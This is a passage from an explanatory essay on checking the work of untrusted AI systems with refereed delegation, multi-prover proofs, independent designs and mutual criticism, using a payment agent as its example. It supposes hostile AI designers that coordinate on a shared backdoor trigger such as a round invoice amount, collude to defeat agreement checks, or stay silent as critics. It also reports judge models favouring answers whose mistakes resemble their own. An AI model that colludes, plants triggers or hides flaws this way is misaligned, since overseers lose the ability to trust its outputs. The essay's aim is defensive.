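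The company could use this to check a training run. Donaghy and colleagues reproducibly trained a language model in 80,957 steps. If two AI systems each repeated the run and got different weights, 17 comparisons would be enough to find a step they disagreed about, and the company would have to repeat only that step. This is far more reliable than spot checks, which would probably miss a single false step.

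The result holds under four conditions. At least one party must be honest and carry out the whole computation correctly. The program must be deterministic, so that honest parties always agree. It must be infeasible for anyone to find two different states with the same fingerprint, which is a hardness assumption about the hash function that produces the fingerprints. And the checker must be able to carry out any single step. The parties don't need to be kept apart, because a liar gains nothing from seeing the honest party's answers. The method also works with more than two parties, as long as at least one is honest.

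Refereed delegation establishes only what a given program outputs. This is useful if, for example, the program is a sound verification tool that takes too long for the company to run. It doesn't help with a question such as whether a clerk would approve an invoice, which no agreed program can answer. *Refereed Learning* (2025) includes a procedure for questions whose true answers the checker can look up with some effort. The first time the two parties disagree, the checker looks up the answer and from then on relies only on the party that was right.

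This procedure assumes that the honest party never makes a mistake. If an honest AI system misjudged one invoice that a hostile system got right, the checker would rely on the hostile system for everything that followed. To guard against this, the company would have to give each party more chances and so ask its clerks more often.

### Provers who cannot talk to each other

A different kind of proof, the multi-prover interactive proof, works even if every prover is dishonest, provided they can't communicate while being questioned. Two or more provers agree on a strategy in advance, and the checker then questions them separately. MIP is the class of questions for which such provers can convince a fast checker of every "yes" answer but have little chance of convincing it of a false one. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1990 that MIP = NEXP, the class of questions for which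 every "yes" answer has a certificate that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. A single prover can convince a fast checker only of answers to questions in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is a smaller class.

A single prover can adjust each answer to fit the questions that came before. Questioning two provers separately, as police do with suspects, lets the checker catch this. The checker asks the first prover a series of questions and the second just one of them, chosen at random. The second prover doesn't know what else the first was asked, so its answer can depend only on the question it hears. Its possible answers therefore form a table fixed before the questioning began. If the first prover departs from that table on even one of 20 questions, the checker has at least a 1 in 20 chance of noticing, and it can repeat the procedure many times. This lets it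 spot-check an exponentially long certificate that nobody could read in full.

The theorem requires that no prover learn or predict the questions the checker asks another, so the checker's random choices must stay secret. The problem being checked must also have a precise mathematical form, and honest provers may need exponential time to answer. For the payment agent, the additional power of multiple provers is unnecessary even in theory, because a single prover could show that the agent is safe on all invoices of a given length.

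Since the provers may plan together, the theorem holds even if they are two copies of the same AI system. Simpler comparisons lack this protection. If the company asks two copies whether a design is safe, their agreement is almost no evidence that they are right, because identical systems tend to reach the same conclusion without communicating. Different systems may do so too if they learned from the same texts or from each other's outputs.

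A common interest can have the same effect between otherwise unrelated systems. The economist Thomas Schelling reported in 1960 that when people had to meet a stranger in New York without arranging a time or place, most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. Two hostile designers might similarly choose the same obvious trigger, such as an invoice for a certain round amount. Requiring all agents to agree would then fail if none of them was sound. The common interest would also undermine refereed delegation, since none of the parties would be honest.

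The company can reduce this risk by including a program written by people or by an older or weaker system from a different developer. That program may hold more invoices than necessary, but its author is less likely to share the other designers' interests or guess their trigger.

### What to compare when designs differ

Payment orders are fairly easy to compare because they have only a few fields. But even good agents will sometimes produce different orders, for example when one agent combines two invoices into a single payment. Knight and Leveson faced a similar problem with rounding. They gave all the students the same function for comparing decimal numbers, because otherwise small differences in arithmetic would have made correct programs appear to disagree.

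The company might also want to compare the agents' intermediate results to catch errors earlier, but this makes the designs less independent. In the UCLA experiment, the programs had to produce certain intermediate values in a fixed order, and the researchers concluded that programmers should not introduce their own internal variables. Knight and Leveson objected that the designs had become practically identical.

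Outputs are hardest to compare when the agents have to negotiate with suppliers. Two good agents would write different letters and receive different replies, so after a few days they would be dealing with different situations. A voter could still check whether they give the same answer to a narrow question, such as whether to accept a particular contract, but it could not compare their overall conduct.

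Proofs avoid this problem because the company checks each design against the specification, not against the other designs, so two agents with nothing in common can both have valid proofs. With proofs, independent designers are more useful for checking the specification itself. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that began with two independent formal specifications, which were checked mathematically for consistency before development continued. The company could similarly have several AI systems translate its payment rule into formal logic and require a proof that the translations are equivalent. If they aren't, the rule's wording is probably ambiguous or one of the translators made a mistake. For example, one translation might treat two accounts with the same number at different banks as the same account. Even equivalent translations may all contain the same misunderstanding.

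The designers can also criticize each other's work. The company could ask each of them for an invoice that makes a rival's agent pay an unlisted account, and test the invoice with the bank disconnected. The critic's motives don't matter, because a false accusation fails the test. One honest critic who can find the flaw is enough. If no critic finds anything, that is much weaker evidence, because they may share a blind spot or an interest in keeping quiet, or the design may contain a backdoor that no efficient critic could activate.

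A critic's opinion is worth less than an example the company can test. Goel and colleagues had nine AI models judge the answers of 39 others and found, after adjusting for accuracy, that each judge still tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. A company that asks one AI system to approve another's design may therefore get approval for the mistakes that both systems would make.
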